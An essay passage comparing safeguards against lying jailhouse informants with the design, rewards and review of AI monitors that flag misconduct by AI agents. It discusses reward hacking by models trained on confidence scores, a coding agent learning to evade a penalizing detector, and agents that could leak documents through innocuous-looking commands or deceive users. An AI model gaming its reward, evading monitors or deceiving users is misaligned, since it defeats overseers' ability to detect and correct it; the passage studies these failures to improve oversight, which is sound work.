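Disclosing a deal to the jury could deter the witness from lying, or it could help jurors recognize a lie. Robertson and Winkelman tested the effect on witnesses in their experiment about the governor's aide. They told half of the participants, twice, that the jury would hear about any deal. The reminder made little difference: 54% of those participants agreed to lie, compared with 56% of the others, who may have assumed that the jury would find out anyway. Robertson and Winkelman had expected the reminder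 to increase lying, because advisers in other experiments gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest.

In another experiment, Robertson and Winkelman asked some people to play the aide and others to serve as jurors and judge the governor and the chief executive. Each juror read one of three versions of the case.

| What jurors learned about the aide | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
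| The aide did not testify | 25% |
| The aide testified, with immunity that depended on helping the prosecution | 44% |
| The aide testified, with immunity whatever he said | 50% |

The aide's testimony made jurors much more likely to convict, even when they knew it had been given in exchange for immunity. The difference between 44% and 50% was not statistically significant. Afterwards, jurors who had heard the testimony given for immunity estimated that 40% of witnesses in that position would lie to get it. Among the people playing the aide, 51% did, so the jurors underestimated the danger but were well aware of it.

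Robertson and Winkelman correctly conclude that disclosure had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. If every truthful aide would have testified, the rates of lying under each kind of immunity imply that the testimony had a likelihood ratio of about 2.0 when immunity depended on it and 3.6 when it did not. A rational juror who started with a 50% probability of guilt should end at about 66% in the first case and 78% in the second. Votes to convict are not the same as probabilities, but this suggests that a sensible discount might have been around 12 percentage points. With about 70 jurors in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of that size.

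Other studies disagree about whether jurors discount a rewarded informant. Verdicts were no different when jurors knew of an incentive in the first experiment on jailhouse informants and several later ones, which Mecikalski and colleagues review. But Maeder and Pica found in 2014 that jurors convicted less often when the informant had an incentive. *Juror Perceptions of Incentivized Informant Testimony*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, reports the same result from an experiment in which 886 people watched a video of the testimony. They also rated the rewarded informant as less credible. This experiment is stronger evidence than the one on the governor's aide, because its groups were more than twice as large and its jurors saw a witness instead of reading about one.

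In the two studies that found a discount, the discount did not depend on the size of the reward. In the Irvine experiment, jurors convicted about as often whether the informant stood to save one year or ten of a 20-year sentence, and they responded in much the same way when he only hoped for leniency. Jurors can therefore allow for a vague deal if they hear about it, but they apparently do not recognize that a larger reward attracts more liars, as it did in the murder story.

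This may be partly because people tend to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances. In one study that Mecikalski and colleagues describe, 73% of participants attributed the informant's testimony to a personal motive, such as a wish to do the right thing, whether or not he had received a reward. Jurors may also assume that a prosecutor would not call a witness he did not believe.

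Most of these experiments measured the opinions of individuals, but real jurors discuss the case. Golding, Neuschatz and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Jailhouse Informant Testimony on Jury Deliberation*, had 291 students hear a murder case in juries of five or six. Juries that heard an informant convicted more often than juries that did not. Discussion helped the defendant somewhat, since jurors who initially favoured conviction were more likely than the others to change their minds. Juries that convicted and juries that acquitted both talked mainly about the informant, but they disagreed about whether he was reliable.

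For an AI monitor, disclosure would mean telling reviewers how its developer had trained or rewarded it, including, for instance, whether it had earned points for every flag that earlier reviewers upheld. One team may train the monitor while another reviews its flags, so the reviewers may not know how it was rewarded, just as the trial prosecutor in *Giglio* did not know what a colleague had promised the witness. The duty to disclose would therefore have to fall on the company as a whole. If the company learned that a monitor's flags were unreliable, it should also tell the reviewers and reopen decisions based on those flags, much as a prosecutor must correct false testimony.

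Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers judge flags better after such a disclosure. The jury experiments suggest that reviewers might become more sceptical without knowing how sceptical to be. A company can help them by disclosing what share of the monitor's flags are correct. Knowing that the share is about 2% is much more useful to a reviewer than knowing that the monitor earns a point for every flag.

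### Warnings and expert witnesses

Judges can also warn jurors directly. Connecticut has required a special instruction about jailhouse informants since 2005. According to the Innocence Project's *In-Custody Informants in Connecticut (2005)*, the instruction tells jurors to examine this testimony more carefully than other evidence. It lists factors to consider, including the informant's criminal record, any benefit he received or expects, his testimony in other cases, and whether he has changed his story. Robinson (2021), in *State v. Jones*, explains that the state's supreme court later declined to require the same instruction for every witness who might benefit from testifying.

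*Do Judicial Instructions Aid in Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Jailhouse Informants?* (Wetmore and colleagues, 2020) tested this instruction against a standard one and a more detailed one. Participants read a trial transcript with either a reliable or an unreliable informant. They rated the unreliable informant as less honest and trustworthy, but neither this nor the instructions affected their verdicts. The participants had evidently noticed the warning signs but needed help acting on them, which a longer list of warning signs did not provide.

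Even a warning that changes verdicts may not make them more accurate. Robertson and Winkelman cite a test in which New Jersey's instruction on eyewitnesses made mock jurors rely less on eyewitnesses, whether their evidence was good or poor. In the terms used for monitors, the instruction raised the threshold for believing a witness without making jurors better at telling good witnesses from bad.

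Expert witnesses could explain how informants obtain details and what they receive for testifying. In The Appeal's *Why Juries Need Expert Help Assessing Jailhouse Informants*, Natapoff describes how a Connecticut judge refused to let her do this in the murder trial of George Leniart. The prosecution's main witnesses included an alleged accomplice and three jailhouse informants. The state's supreme court upheld the decision in 2019, reasoning that jurors already knew from popular culture about the problems with informants. One judge dissented in part, arguing in *State v. Leniart (First Concurrence and Dissent)* that the subject was beyond the average juror's knowledge.

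Experiments offer little support for either view. If jurors already understood the problem, they should adjust for the size of a reward, and they don't. But Robertson and Winkelman cite two studies in which an expert's explanation made no difference to mock jurors. Experts may be more useful when they tell the jury something specific about the informant in the case, although these studies did not test that.

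The equivalent for an AI monitor is a warning in the instructions to whoever reviews its flags. If the reviewer is another model, the warning could affect it more than it affects jurors, because changing a model's instructions can greatly alter how readily it accuses. But the warning could also produce the same indiscriminate scepticism as New Jersey's instruction. A company could test this by giving the reviewer flags already known to be true or false, with and without the warning, and checking whether the warning makes it reject more false flags without also rejecting more true ones. The test would be inexpensive, but it is only a proposal so far.

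### Connecticut's reliability hearings

A judge can hold a hearing before the trial and keep an unreliable informant from testifying to the jury. Robertson and Winkelman propose such a hearing for every rewarded witness, modelled on how courts already screen scientific experts. To admit the testimony, the judge would have to find that the witness would be unlikely to give it if it were false, given the reward. This is the right test because it concerns the false alarm rate in the likelihood ratio. Robertson and Winkelman acknowledge that applying it would involve a lot of speculation.

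Connecticut introduced hearings in 2019. Under the Connecticut General Statutes' *Hearing re reliability and admissibility of jailhouse witness testimony in criminal prosecutions* (2023), a defendant charged with murder or certain serious sexual offences can ask for one. The judge reviews the evidence and the information that prosecutors have disclosed, and may consider five factors:

1. how far other evidence confirms the testimony;
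2. how specific the testimony is;
3. how far it contains details that only the offender would know;
4. how far the informant could have learned those details from someone other than the defendant;
5. how he first came forward, including whether he was answering a leading question.

The fourth factor is an essential check on the third. Leslie White could supply details that seemed known only to the offender because officials gave them to him over the telephone. Mecikalski and colleagues report that in trials of men whom DNA later cleared, prosecution informants gave an average of 4.5 details about the crime, about two-thirds of them accurate. Of the 28 informants who gave accurate details, four gave some that were not available to the public. Because the defendants were innocent, these details must have come from a source other than their confessions.

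Connecticut's lawmakers weakened the reliability test in the same year they created it. The original act required prosecutors to show that the testimony was more likely than not to be reliable. An amendment reduced this to a "prima facie showing", which means enough evidence to support a finding of reliability if nothing contradicts it. The Connecticut General Statutes (2023) also define "jailhouse witness" broadly, to include a prisoner who reports something a suspect told him outside jail.

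The Connecticut Supreme Court has considered such hearings in at least two murder cases, and in both it upheld the decision to admit the testimony. In *State v. Bember* (2024), the prosecution relied almost entirely on two men who faced charges over a different killing and had made cooperation deals. One said he had driven the car on the night of the murder, and the other, a close friend of Tyhitt Bember, said that Bember had confessed to him. The trial judge found them reliable, partly because he had believed them when they testified in another case. The Supreme Court ruled that he should not have used that impression and told judges to rely on objective criteria that both sides can examine, but it decided that the error had made no difference. The prosecution also had independent evidence, including telephone data that placed Bember near the scene and a revolver he had given to his girlfriend.

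The informant in the second case, Danny Vazquez, was even less important to the prosecution. In *State v. Jacques* (2025), the judges of the Supreme Court of Connecticut agreed that independent evidence had confirmed specific details of his testimony. Dannehy's opinion for the court described the other evidence, which included blood on Jean Jacques's shoes and trousers that was consistent with the victim's DNA.

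Two appeals cannot show how often judges exclude informants at these hearings. Defendants who win the hearing have no reason to appeal, so appeals come from cases in which the judge admitted the testimony. There appears to be no published count of the hearings or their results. The law may also discourage prosecutors from offering their weakest informants, an effect that would not appear in any court decision.

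Covey expects little from such hearings, because judges are no better than jurors at recognizing lies and may be more inclined to think the defendant guilty. In one experiment described by Mecikalski and colleagues, ten prisoners recorded a true confession to their own crime and a false one to another crime. Students and police officers judged 64% of the true confessions to be true, but also 56% of the false ones. Their belief in a confession was therefore almost no evidence that it was true (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1). The police were less accurate than the students. Covey also argues that a judge may be reluctant to imply that a prosecutor put forward a liar. His evidence comes mostly from how judges treat police officers and forensic experts, so it applies to informants by analogy. These doubts apply most to a judge who relies on his impression of the witness, and less to one who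 checks whether the informant could have read the details in a newspaper.

Companies already screen the flags of some AI monitors, and this safeguard has been tested the most directly. In Claude Code, a second stage that screens the first stage's flags raised the likelihood ratio of a decision to block an action from about 11 to roughly 200, but it also increased misses. No court can make a similar calculation for its hearings. However, the first stage was not rewarded for getting its flags past the second, and nobody has tested whether screening would still work on a monitor trained to get its flags accepted.

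### Records of past accusations

Knowing how often an informant has accused people before can help a fact-finder, but a list of past cases does not show which accusations were true. The Connecticut General Statutes' *Tracking and reporting of use of testimony by jailhouse witnesses* (2026) now requires each state's attorney's office to record what jailhouse witnesses say, even if they never testify at a trial, along with any benefit the office gives or may give them. The office must send these records to a state planning office. The Innocence Project's *In-Custody Informants in Connecticut (2019)* calls the system the first of its kind. A prosecutor could learn from it that an informant in a new case has already reported several other confessions, as the Los Angeles informants often had.

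The case of Bobby Joe Maxwell shows how much such a record can prove. A jury convicted him of several murders, largely because Sidney Storch, the Los Angeles informant who coached other prisoners, said that Maxwell had confessed to him. Covey recounts that a federal appeals court eventually threw out the convictions because of extensive evidence that Storch was a habitual liar. The Supreme Court declined California's request to intervene, but Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the evidence allowed but did not require the conclusion that Storch had invented this confession. Justice Sotomayor replied that it was possible Storch had told the truth just this once, but "not reasonable" to think so.

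Maxwell needed decades of evidence about Storch because there was no direct way to test what Storch had said about him. Most defendants have no such evidence. Among the first 200 people exonerated by DNA, none of those convicted partly on a jailhouse informant's testimony had challenged the conviction by arguing that the informant made it up. Covey reports that this was probably because they could find no evidence to prove it.

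A monitor's record can be much more informative than a witness's, because the company can show the monitor's error rates on tests with known answers beside each flag. This would also satisfy the Connecticut court's demand for objective criteria. The court told judges to ignore their private impressions, and a reviewer who trusts a monitor because it "is usually right" is relying on the same kind of impression.

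The record would be useful only if it covered different kinds of accusation separately, such as quoted commands and claims about an agent's intentions, and started again whenever the developer retrained the monitor. Researchers have measured the error rates of many monitors, including the 22 that Yang and colleagues tested. But no published study appears to have checked whether reviewers make better decisions when shown those rates.

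### Why corroboration must be independent

Some American jurisdictions require other evidence to support certain kinds of rewarded testimony. That evidence is valuable only if the testimony did not help produce it. If an informant's story influences a forensic examiner, the examiner's conclusion partly repeats the story, and the jury counts the same evidence twice.

Mecikalski and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this with handwriting. Participants read about a robbery in which the offender had left a note, and compared the note with a sample of the suspect's writing. Some also read testimony from a jailhouse informant, who got the details of the crime either right or wrong. Participants were more likely to say that the handwriting matched if they had read accurate testimony than if they had read inaccurate testimony or none. The informant's testimony had changed how they saw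 the handwriting, even though he had said nothing about it.

In another experiment, participants watched a surveillance video of a robbery and tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. Some then learned that a jailhouse informant's testimony contradicted their choice. When they looked at the same line-up again, 80% of them changed their identification. Among people who had picked nobody the first time, 52% picked someone after learning of an informant's testimony, compared with 32% of those who weren't told of any. An eyewitness who has heard the informant's account may therefore seem to confirm it without remembering anything new.

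The same thing can happen to professionals. Robertson and Winkelman cite a criminal case in which DNA analysts knew that a rewarded witness had accused the defendant, and concluded they could not exclude him as a source of the DNA. Researchers later gave the same evidence to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the testimony. Only one agreed with the original conclusion.

For an AI monitor, independent corroboration would mean a second reviewer who judges the transcript without seeing the flag. The monitor in the earlier example raised 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Suppose a reviewer working alone would find misconduct in 90% of the guilty transcripts and 20% of the innocent ones. Suppose also that a reviewer who sees the flag accepts it half the time and otherwise judges as if working alone.

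| Second reviewer | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Share of upheld flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| Has not seen the flag | about 8 | about 20 | about 29% |
| Has seen the flag | about 9 | about 60 | about 12% |

These rates are invented, but they show how a review can look thorough yet add little. The reviewer who has seen the flag agrees with the monitor more often, and a company could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the monitor is accurate.

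To hide the flag from the reviewer, the company must mix unflagged transcripts with the flagged ones. Otherwise the reviewer knows that every transcript is under suspicion. This adds to the work, but some of the extra transcripts could be cases where the correct answer is already known, which would measure the reviewer's accuracy. The reviewer should also be a person or a different kind of model, because a copy of the monitor is likely to make the same mistakes even if it never sees the flag.

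The evidence on blind review of AI monitors is only indirect. In OpenAI's experiment with "flawless" code, reviewers who had read a critique were more likely to mark the code down, but the critique may have shown them real faults or swayed them. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own actions better in a new conversation. This supports a fresh look in general, but it concerns models' leniency toward their own actions, not deference to someone else's accusation.

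### Recording and Covey's proposed ban

A recording is the most direct corroboration because it shows whether the defendant said what the informant claims. Mecikalski and colleagues report that reformers have recommended that officials record all their dealings with informants. These recordings would show whether a detective had supplied the informant with details, and might discourage detectives from doing so.

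Covey would go much further and ban testimony from jailhouse informants, with a possible exception for electronically recorded confessions. He argues that cross-examination, disclosure and hearings might help in some cases, but that prisoners would still have the same reasons to lie, and defendants would find the lies just as hard to disprove.

The Supreme Court declined to adopt a similar rule in *Kansas v. Ventris* (2009). An informant whom police had placed in Donnie Ray Ventris's cell testified that Ventris had confessed to shooting and robbing a man. Ventris's lawyers and their supporters asked the Court to exclude statements obtained this way unless other evidence confirmed them. The Court answered that weighing a witness's credibility is the jury's job. The jury had acquitted Ventris of murder and convicted him of robbery and burglary, so it had not accepted everything the informant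 said.

A ban would prevent some wrongful convictions, but it would also exclude true confessions that nobody recorded. Robertson and Winkelman point out that the net effect on accuracy depends on how many of each there are, which nobody knows. They note that informants could still be useful under a ban, because the government could reward them for wearing a recording device or leading investigators to physical evidence. Los Angeles prosecutors have rarely called jail informants since the scandal, which suggests a large office can manage without them.

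Even a recorded confession can be unreliable if the informant forced it. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), an informant offered to protect a prisoner from other inmates, but only if he explained what had happened to a murdered girl. The Supreme Court ruled that the confession was coerced and that the jury should not have heard it. A recording would have confirmed what the prisoner said but would not have made it more trustworthy.

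Almost all of an AI monitor's accusations are about recorded events, so Covey's exception would cover most of them. The equivalent of his ban would be to reject any flag that does not cite a specific passage in the log. Software could check that the passage exists and discard the flag if it does not. The company would also need to keep a record of the monitor's instructions, since they might contain the equivalent of a leading question, such as a request to explain why a transcript is suspicious.

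Researchers have tested parts of this safeguard, with mixed results. In Yang and colleagues' test, requiring monitors to quote their evidence increased false alarms about safety violations. OpenCodeReview, which deletes comments that the code contradicts, had relatively high precision. The results may differ because OpenCodeReview checks each comment against the code, while Yang and colleagues' method asked the monitors to supply the evidence themselves. A company should therefore have reviewers examine the evidence a monitor cites, rather than believe a flag because it includes a citation.

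A strict citation rule could also protect guilty agents. An agent might leak a document through a series of commands that each look harmless, so no single passage would prove the leak. The monitor could cite every command, but its accusation would still depend on how it had connected them.

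## Safeguards that change what the accuser is rewarded for

A court or company can also change the reward so that an accuser does not gain from a false accusation, even one the fact-finder would have believed. Most proposals come from law and economics, and most of the evidence comes from experiments with people. Researchers have trained language models with some of the same kinds of reward, but not to monitor other models.

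### Rewarding a witness before knowing whom he helps

Robertson and Winkelman point out that a prosecutor's reward does two jobs at once. It persuades a reluctant witness to say what he knows, and it persuades him to say something that helps the prosecution, since only prosecutors can grant it. Their "blinding" proposal would reward the witness for speaking but not for taking a side. It would work roughly like this:

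1. A prosecutor on the case establishes that the witness has material information, for example that he saw who fired the gun.
2. The witness swears that he will testify about it, but does not commit himself to a particular account.
3. The prosecutor applies to a senior official for a benefit, leaving out anything that would show which side the testimony favours.
4. The official makes a final decision on the benefit.
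5. The witness testifies. He loses the benefit if he refuses to answer or claims to know nothing, but not if his answers help the defendant.

Federal law already requires a senior Justice Department official to approve grants of use immunity. The department also hides the defendant's race from the officials who make the final decision on seeking the death penalty.

The weak point is that the prosecutor on the case would still know what the witness planned to say and would apply only for helpful witnesses. Robertson and Winkelman suggest letting the witness talk freely at this stage without binding him to what he says. He could then tell the prosecutor one thing and the jury another, and keep his benefit. This might work once, but an informant who expects to need another favour has good reason to stick to the story the prosecutor liked.

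Robertson and Winkelman accept that a witness could also pretend to know something, but argue that such lies would no longer systematically favour conviction. This is plausible for someone who claims to have seen a crime, but much less so for a jailhouse informant. The hearsay rule usually keeps out a defendant's own denial when the defence offers it, so almost the only useful thing an informant can report is a confession. The official would therefore know whom the testimony helped without being told.

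### Why some witnesses lied without a reward

In their third experiment, Robertson and Winkelman used the story about the governor's aide to test whether fewer people would lie if their reward didn't depend on what they said. Some participants learned that they would get immunity only if they confirmed the FBI's false theory. Others learned that a judge had already signed their immunity, that it would stand whatever they said, and that the FBI just wanted the truth. With conditional immunity, 51% agreed to lie, compared with 28% with unconditional immunity.

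The difference is statistically significant, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 39 percentage points, assuming the experiment's 351 participants were evenly divided among its five groups. The experiment left out the prosecutor who chooses which witnesses to put forward, so it tested an ideal version of blinding.

The remaining 28% had nothing to gain by lying. Robertson and Winkelman suggest that some deferred to the government's view that the two men were corrupt, and that others wanted to return the favour of immunity. They also cite research in which witnesses slanted their testimony towards whichever side had called them. Blinding would not remove any of these influences, because the witness would still know who had called him and who had granted the benefit.

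### Penalties for testimony that proves wrong

Perjury law rarely threatens an informant. To convict him, a prosecutor would have to prove that a private conversation never took place, which is as hard for the prosecutor as it was for the defendant. According to Cooter and Emons, perjury charges almost never follow when witnesses contradict each other. Prosecutors tend to bring them when they cannot prove an underlying crime, when an official has lied repeatedly, or when there is clear proof that someone lied for gain. The accused usually cannot sue the informant either, because American law protects testimony from defamation claims.

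Cooter and Emons propose a "truth bond", a sum of money that a witness puts up before testifying and forfeits if later evidence proves him wrong, even if nobody shows that he lied. If a witness would gain $10,000 by slanting his testimony and has a 25% chance of exposure, the bond must be at least $40,000 to deter him.

The bond also puts honest witnesses at risk. Suppose that later evidence, when it appears, is always right. A truthful witness who is 95% sure of what he saw has a 5% chance of being wrong and, if he is wrong, a 25% chance of being exposed. His expected loss is $500. If he is only 60% sure, it is $4,000. Cooter and Emons would therefore make the penalty smaller for less certain testimony. Such testimony is also worth less to a liar, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter him.

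*Perjury versus Truth Revelation* (Emons, 2005) concludes that a court using such a system would hear less testimony, but of high quality. Most prisoners could not afford a bond, though a court could in principle use the sentence reduction as the bond and add the years back if the testimony proved false. That would do little if the truth emerged decades later, as it often has with DNA evidence.

### How a penalty can silence honest reporters

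The economic model of whistleblowing by Buccirossi and colleagues shows how to set a penalty that deters liars without deterring everyone else. If a court upholds a report with probability *u*, the report pays on average as long as

penalty / reward < *u* / (1 − *u*).

Suppose that a court upholds 70% of true reports and 20% of false ones. On average, an accuser gains from a true report if the penalty for a rejected report is less than about 2.3 times the reward, and from a false report if the penalty is less than a quarter of the reward. A penalty between those limits therefore encourages only true reports. A smaller penalty would also make false reports worthwhile, while a larger one would discourage even true reports.

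Retaliation lowers the upper limit on the penalty. If the employer can do the employee harm equal to half the reward, making a true report is no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds two-thirds of the reward. If the harm exceeds 70% of the reward, an employee with a true report is better off keeping quiet even without a penalty. A larger reward would solve this, but it would also make lying more attractive and so might require a larger penalty.

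Indiscriminate reporting also weakens deterrence. When employees report only real misconduct, a company that breaks the law can expect to pay 70% of the fine, and a company that obeys it pays nothing. When employees report everything, the law-abiding company can expect to pay 20% of the fine, so breaking the law adds only 50% of the fine to what it expects to pay. Buccirossi and colleagues find that greater court accuracy is the only change with unambiguously good effects. If the court upheld 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones, any penalty between about a ninth of the reward and nine times the reward would deter false reports without deterring true ones.

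### Rewarding reports that someone has confirmed

The best experimental evidence on the timing of a reward comes from Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*. In the laboratory game, an employer could break the rules, an employee saw whether this had happened and could report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. Employers almost always dismissed unproductive employees, who then earned nothing. In some versions, a report could protect an employee from dismissal, so the reward was a job rather than a payment. The table shows how unproductive employees behaved.

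| What earned protection | Reported real misconduct | Reported misconduct that had not happened | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Filing a report | 97% | 81% | 1.2 |
| A report that led to an investigation | 90% | 72% | 1.3 |
| A report that an investigation confirmed | 92% | 19% | 4.8 |

Protecting accusers just for filing a report made the reports almost worthless as evidence, and protecting them only if the report led to an investigation hardly helped. Protecting them only if the report was confirmed removed most of the false reports and kept nearly all the true ones. Under that rule, prosecutors wrongly investigated or wrongly did nothing in 23% of cases, compared with 41% when filing was enough.

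Confirmation still worked when investigations missed 30% of real misconduct. In that case, 86% of these employees reported real misconduct and 22% reported falsely. But the investigations in this game never confirmed a false accusation, and Los Angeles detectives often did the equivalent of confirming one. The result may therefore not apply where the investigator can be fooled.

Money also brings out more reports in most experiments. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found that it did so without substantially displacing other motives. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) found that rewards increased reporting, but so did fines for silence and even simple commands. But rewards can backfire. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin describes a field experiment that asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report on their colleagues' attendance,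 and a moral aversion to being paid for harming others could reverse the effect of the money. Very large rewards may also delay fixing a problem by discouraging employees from raising it inside the company, according to *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (McCombs School of Business).

An AI developer could likewise reward a monitor only for flags that an investigation confirmed. Rewarding flags that led to an investigation, whatever it found, would repeat the mistake in the third row of the table. But rewarding only confirmed flags would not be enough by itself. The employees in the game knew whether the misconduct had happened, and some may have disliked lying, whereas a monitor's judgement is often uncertain. If unconfirmed flags carried no penalty, training would favour flagging every transcript in case one contained misconduct.

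The developer therefore needs to penalize flags that prove wrong, but the whistleblowing model shows that too large a penalty could deter correct flags. If the grader mistakenly rejects 30% of correct flags, a penalty above about 2.3 times the reward would train the monitor to stay silent even when guilt is certain.

### Rewarding correct clearances

The nearest equivalent of blinding for a monitor is to give the same reward for a verdict of innocent as for a verdict of guilty. This is easy with an offered incentive, because the instructions can promise credit for completing a review, whatever the verdict. It does not work for a training reward, because a model learns from differences between scores and would learn nothing from a score that is the same for every verdict. A training reward has to depend on whether the verdict is correct.

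If a correct flag earns *F*, a correct clearance earns *K*, and a mistake earns nothing, the monitor does best by flagging whenever the chance of guilt is above

*K* / (*F* + *K*).

Equal rewards for correct flags and correct clearances set this threshold at 50%. A company that wants to hear about cases with a 20% chance of guilt would have to reward a correct flag four times as much as a correct clearance. The larger reward can reflect how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, so it is not necessarily a bias towards accusation.

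Equal rewards can still fail if nearly all the cases are innocent. With 10 guilty transcripts in 10,000, a monitor that cleared everything would be right 99.9% of the time. One remedy is to train the monitor on equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases, which stopped a model that judged maths solutions from gaming its reward. But the monitor may then judge real cases as if half of them were guilty. If a piece of evidence is nine times as common in guilty transcripts as in innocent ones, a transcript containing it has a 90% chance of being guilty in the balanced training set, but only about a 0.9% chance where one transcript in a thousand is guilty. The developer would have to correct for this before anyone acted on the monitor's verdicts.

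### Scoring a stated probability

A developer can have the monitor output a probability of guilt instead of a verdict. The company then decides how high the probability must be before it acts. Without retraining the monitor, it can set a low threshold for an agent that controls dangerous equipment and a high one for an agent that edits documents.

The reward must make honesty the best policy. One that does is

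score = 1 − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *q* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the agent was guilty and 0 if it was innocent. The squared error (*q* − *y*)² is known as the Brier score. Suppose the monitor believes there is a 20% chance of guilt. If it states 20%, it scores 0.36 when the agent is guilty and 0.96 when it is innocent, for an average of

0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84.

If it exaggerates and states 90%, it scores 0.99 when the agent is guilty but only 0.19 when it is innocent, for an average of 0.35. In general, a monitor that believes the chance is *p* can expect

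1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the probability the monitor states, and it is zero only when that probability matches what the monitor believes. The penalty is the same for understating the probability as for overstating it by the same amount.

A reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one lacks this property. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among fixed options, explains that the average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option. A monitor that estimated a 20% chance of guilt would learn to treat the agent as certainly innocent. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also expects models trained this way to be overconfident.

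A penalty for wrong answers sets a single confidence threshold above which a model should answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding up the rewards for many such thresholds produces a reward under which a model does best by stating its true confidence. From that stated confidence, the company can work out what the model would do under any penalty it might have set.

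### What happened when researchers trained models this way

Damani and colleagues trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence. Its reward was a score for correctness minus the squared error of its confidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers, and 0.03 with the new reward. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On maths problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

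The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar material. Across six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. A monitor will often review projects unlike those in its training, so 0.21 is probably the better guide to what a company could expect. A probability that is typically wrong by 21 percentage points is still too rough to be the only reason for shutting down an agent.

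*SanSi* reports a more modest gain from a reward that is also based on the Brier score. In three training runs, calibration error averaged 0.076, compared with 0.093 for a model trained directly on labelled answers, and accuracy was about the same. The reward can therefore work at least as well as direct training, but this comparison does not measure the harm done by rewarding only correct verdicts.

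A model can also game the reward if it is badly designed. Tan and colleagues trained small models that chose both an answer and a confidence. When the reward depended only on the squared error, the models learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which earns a perfect score, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Adding a reward for correct answers prevented this, but only if it was large enough. When the squared error counted twice as much as correctness, accuracy fell from 21% to under 10% on the hardest questions in one set, and almost to zero on one set of maths problems. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

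A monitor that chose its own accusations could do something similar. It could make absurd accusations, state that each had a 0% chance of being true, and score perfectly. The developer can prevent this by requiring the monitor to state the probability that each transcript contains a specified kind of misconduct. This is an inference from the results on questions and answers, since none of these experiments trained a monitor.

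### Who decides what was true

All these rewards require someone to know whether the agent was guilty. If the developer uses a reviewer's verdict instead of the truth, honest answers no longer earn the highest score. Suppose a monitor believes there is a 20% chance of guilt but a 60% chance that the reviewer will say guilty. Its best answer is 60%, which scores 0.76 on average, while the honest answer of 20% scores 0.60. The reward would then teach the monitor to predict the reviewer's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in marking answers may similarly distort a model's stated confidence.

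Clearances are especially hard to score because developers mostly investigate flagged transcripts. Unless reviewers also examine a random sample of unflagged ones, developers cannot tell a correct clearance from a miss.

An investigation into an agent's intentions, which are harder to check than its commands, may also settle nothing. The monitor's bias then depends on what the developer does with the undecided cases. Suppose that a group of transcripts each have a 20% chance of containing a deliberate deception, and that investigators can prove half of the guilty ones guilty and a tenth of the innocent ones innocent. These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the rule:

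| How the developer treats undecided cases | Probability the monitor learns to state |
|---|---|
| As innocent | 10% |
| By leaving them out of training | 56% |
| As guilty | 92% |

The correct answer is 20%, and no rule produces it. Treating undecided cases as innocent is the same as rewarding only confirmed findings. It teaches the monitor to overlook misconduct that is hard to prove, and over time the company might conclude that its agents rarely deceive anyone. Leaving undecided cases out exaggerates guilt here because investigators can prove guilt more often than innocence. Treating them as guilty means accepting every accusation that nobody can refute, much as Los Angeles officials did with cell confessions.

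A developer can reduce the problem by creating cases in which it knows the truth without an investigation. It can, for example, secretly instruct an agent to deceive a user, remove the instruction from the transcript, and add the transcript to the training set. The monitor would receive credit for recognizing deception that no reviewer could have proved from the transcript. But agents that deceive on instruction may behave differently from agents that deceive for other reasons, so a monitor could do well on these cases and still miss real ones.

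### Separating the payer from the judge

Blinding would take the decision about a witness's reward away from the prosecutor who wants the conviction. Robertson and Winkelman note that the Justice Department already divides some work this way. When investigators seize documents that may contain confidential advice from a lawyer, a "taint team" of prosecutors from outside the case reads them first.

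For an AI monitor, one team could set the training reward using cases with known answers, while another judged the monitor's flags on real work. The monitor would not be trained on the second team's verdicts. If it were, it could learn what those reviewers tend to accept, and their agreement with it would become weaker evidence that it was right. In the closest experimental parallel, the coding agent learned to evade the detector that penalized it but did not learn to evade a detector that researchers had kept out of its training. That experiment studied an agent evading detection, so it supports separate reviewers for monitors only by analogy.

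The separation means giving up the most realistic training examples a company has, which are the verdicts on real flags. A company that wants to train on some of them could appoint new reviewers afterwards. If the same model scored the monitor in training and later reviewed its flags, the separation would be lost, even if a different team ran the model for each task.

The accused party should not control the reward either. In another version of their model, Buccirossi and colleagues let employees report misconduct inside the company. Guilty managers could then pay an employee to keep quiet, so the researchers advise against making whistleblowers report internally first. A team that builds an agent would have a similar conflict of interest if it also set the reward for the agent's monitor. It could raise the penalty for false flags until the monitor flagged almost nothing. Even an honest team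 could do this, because false alarms would interrupt its work every day and it would never notice most misses.
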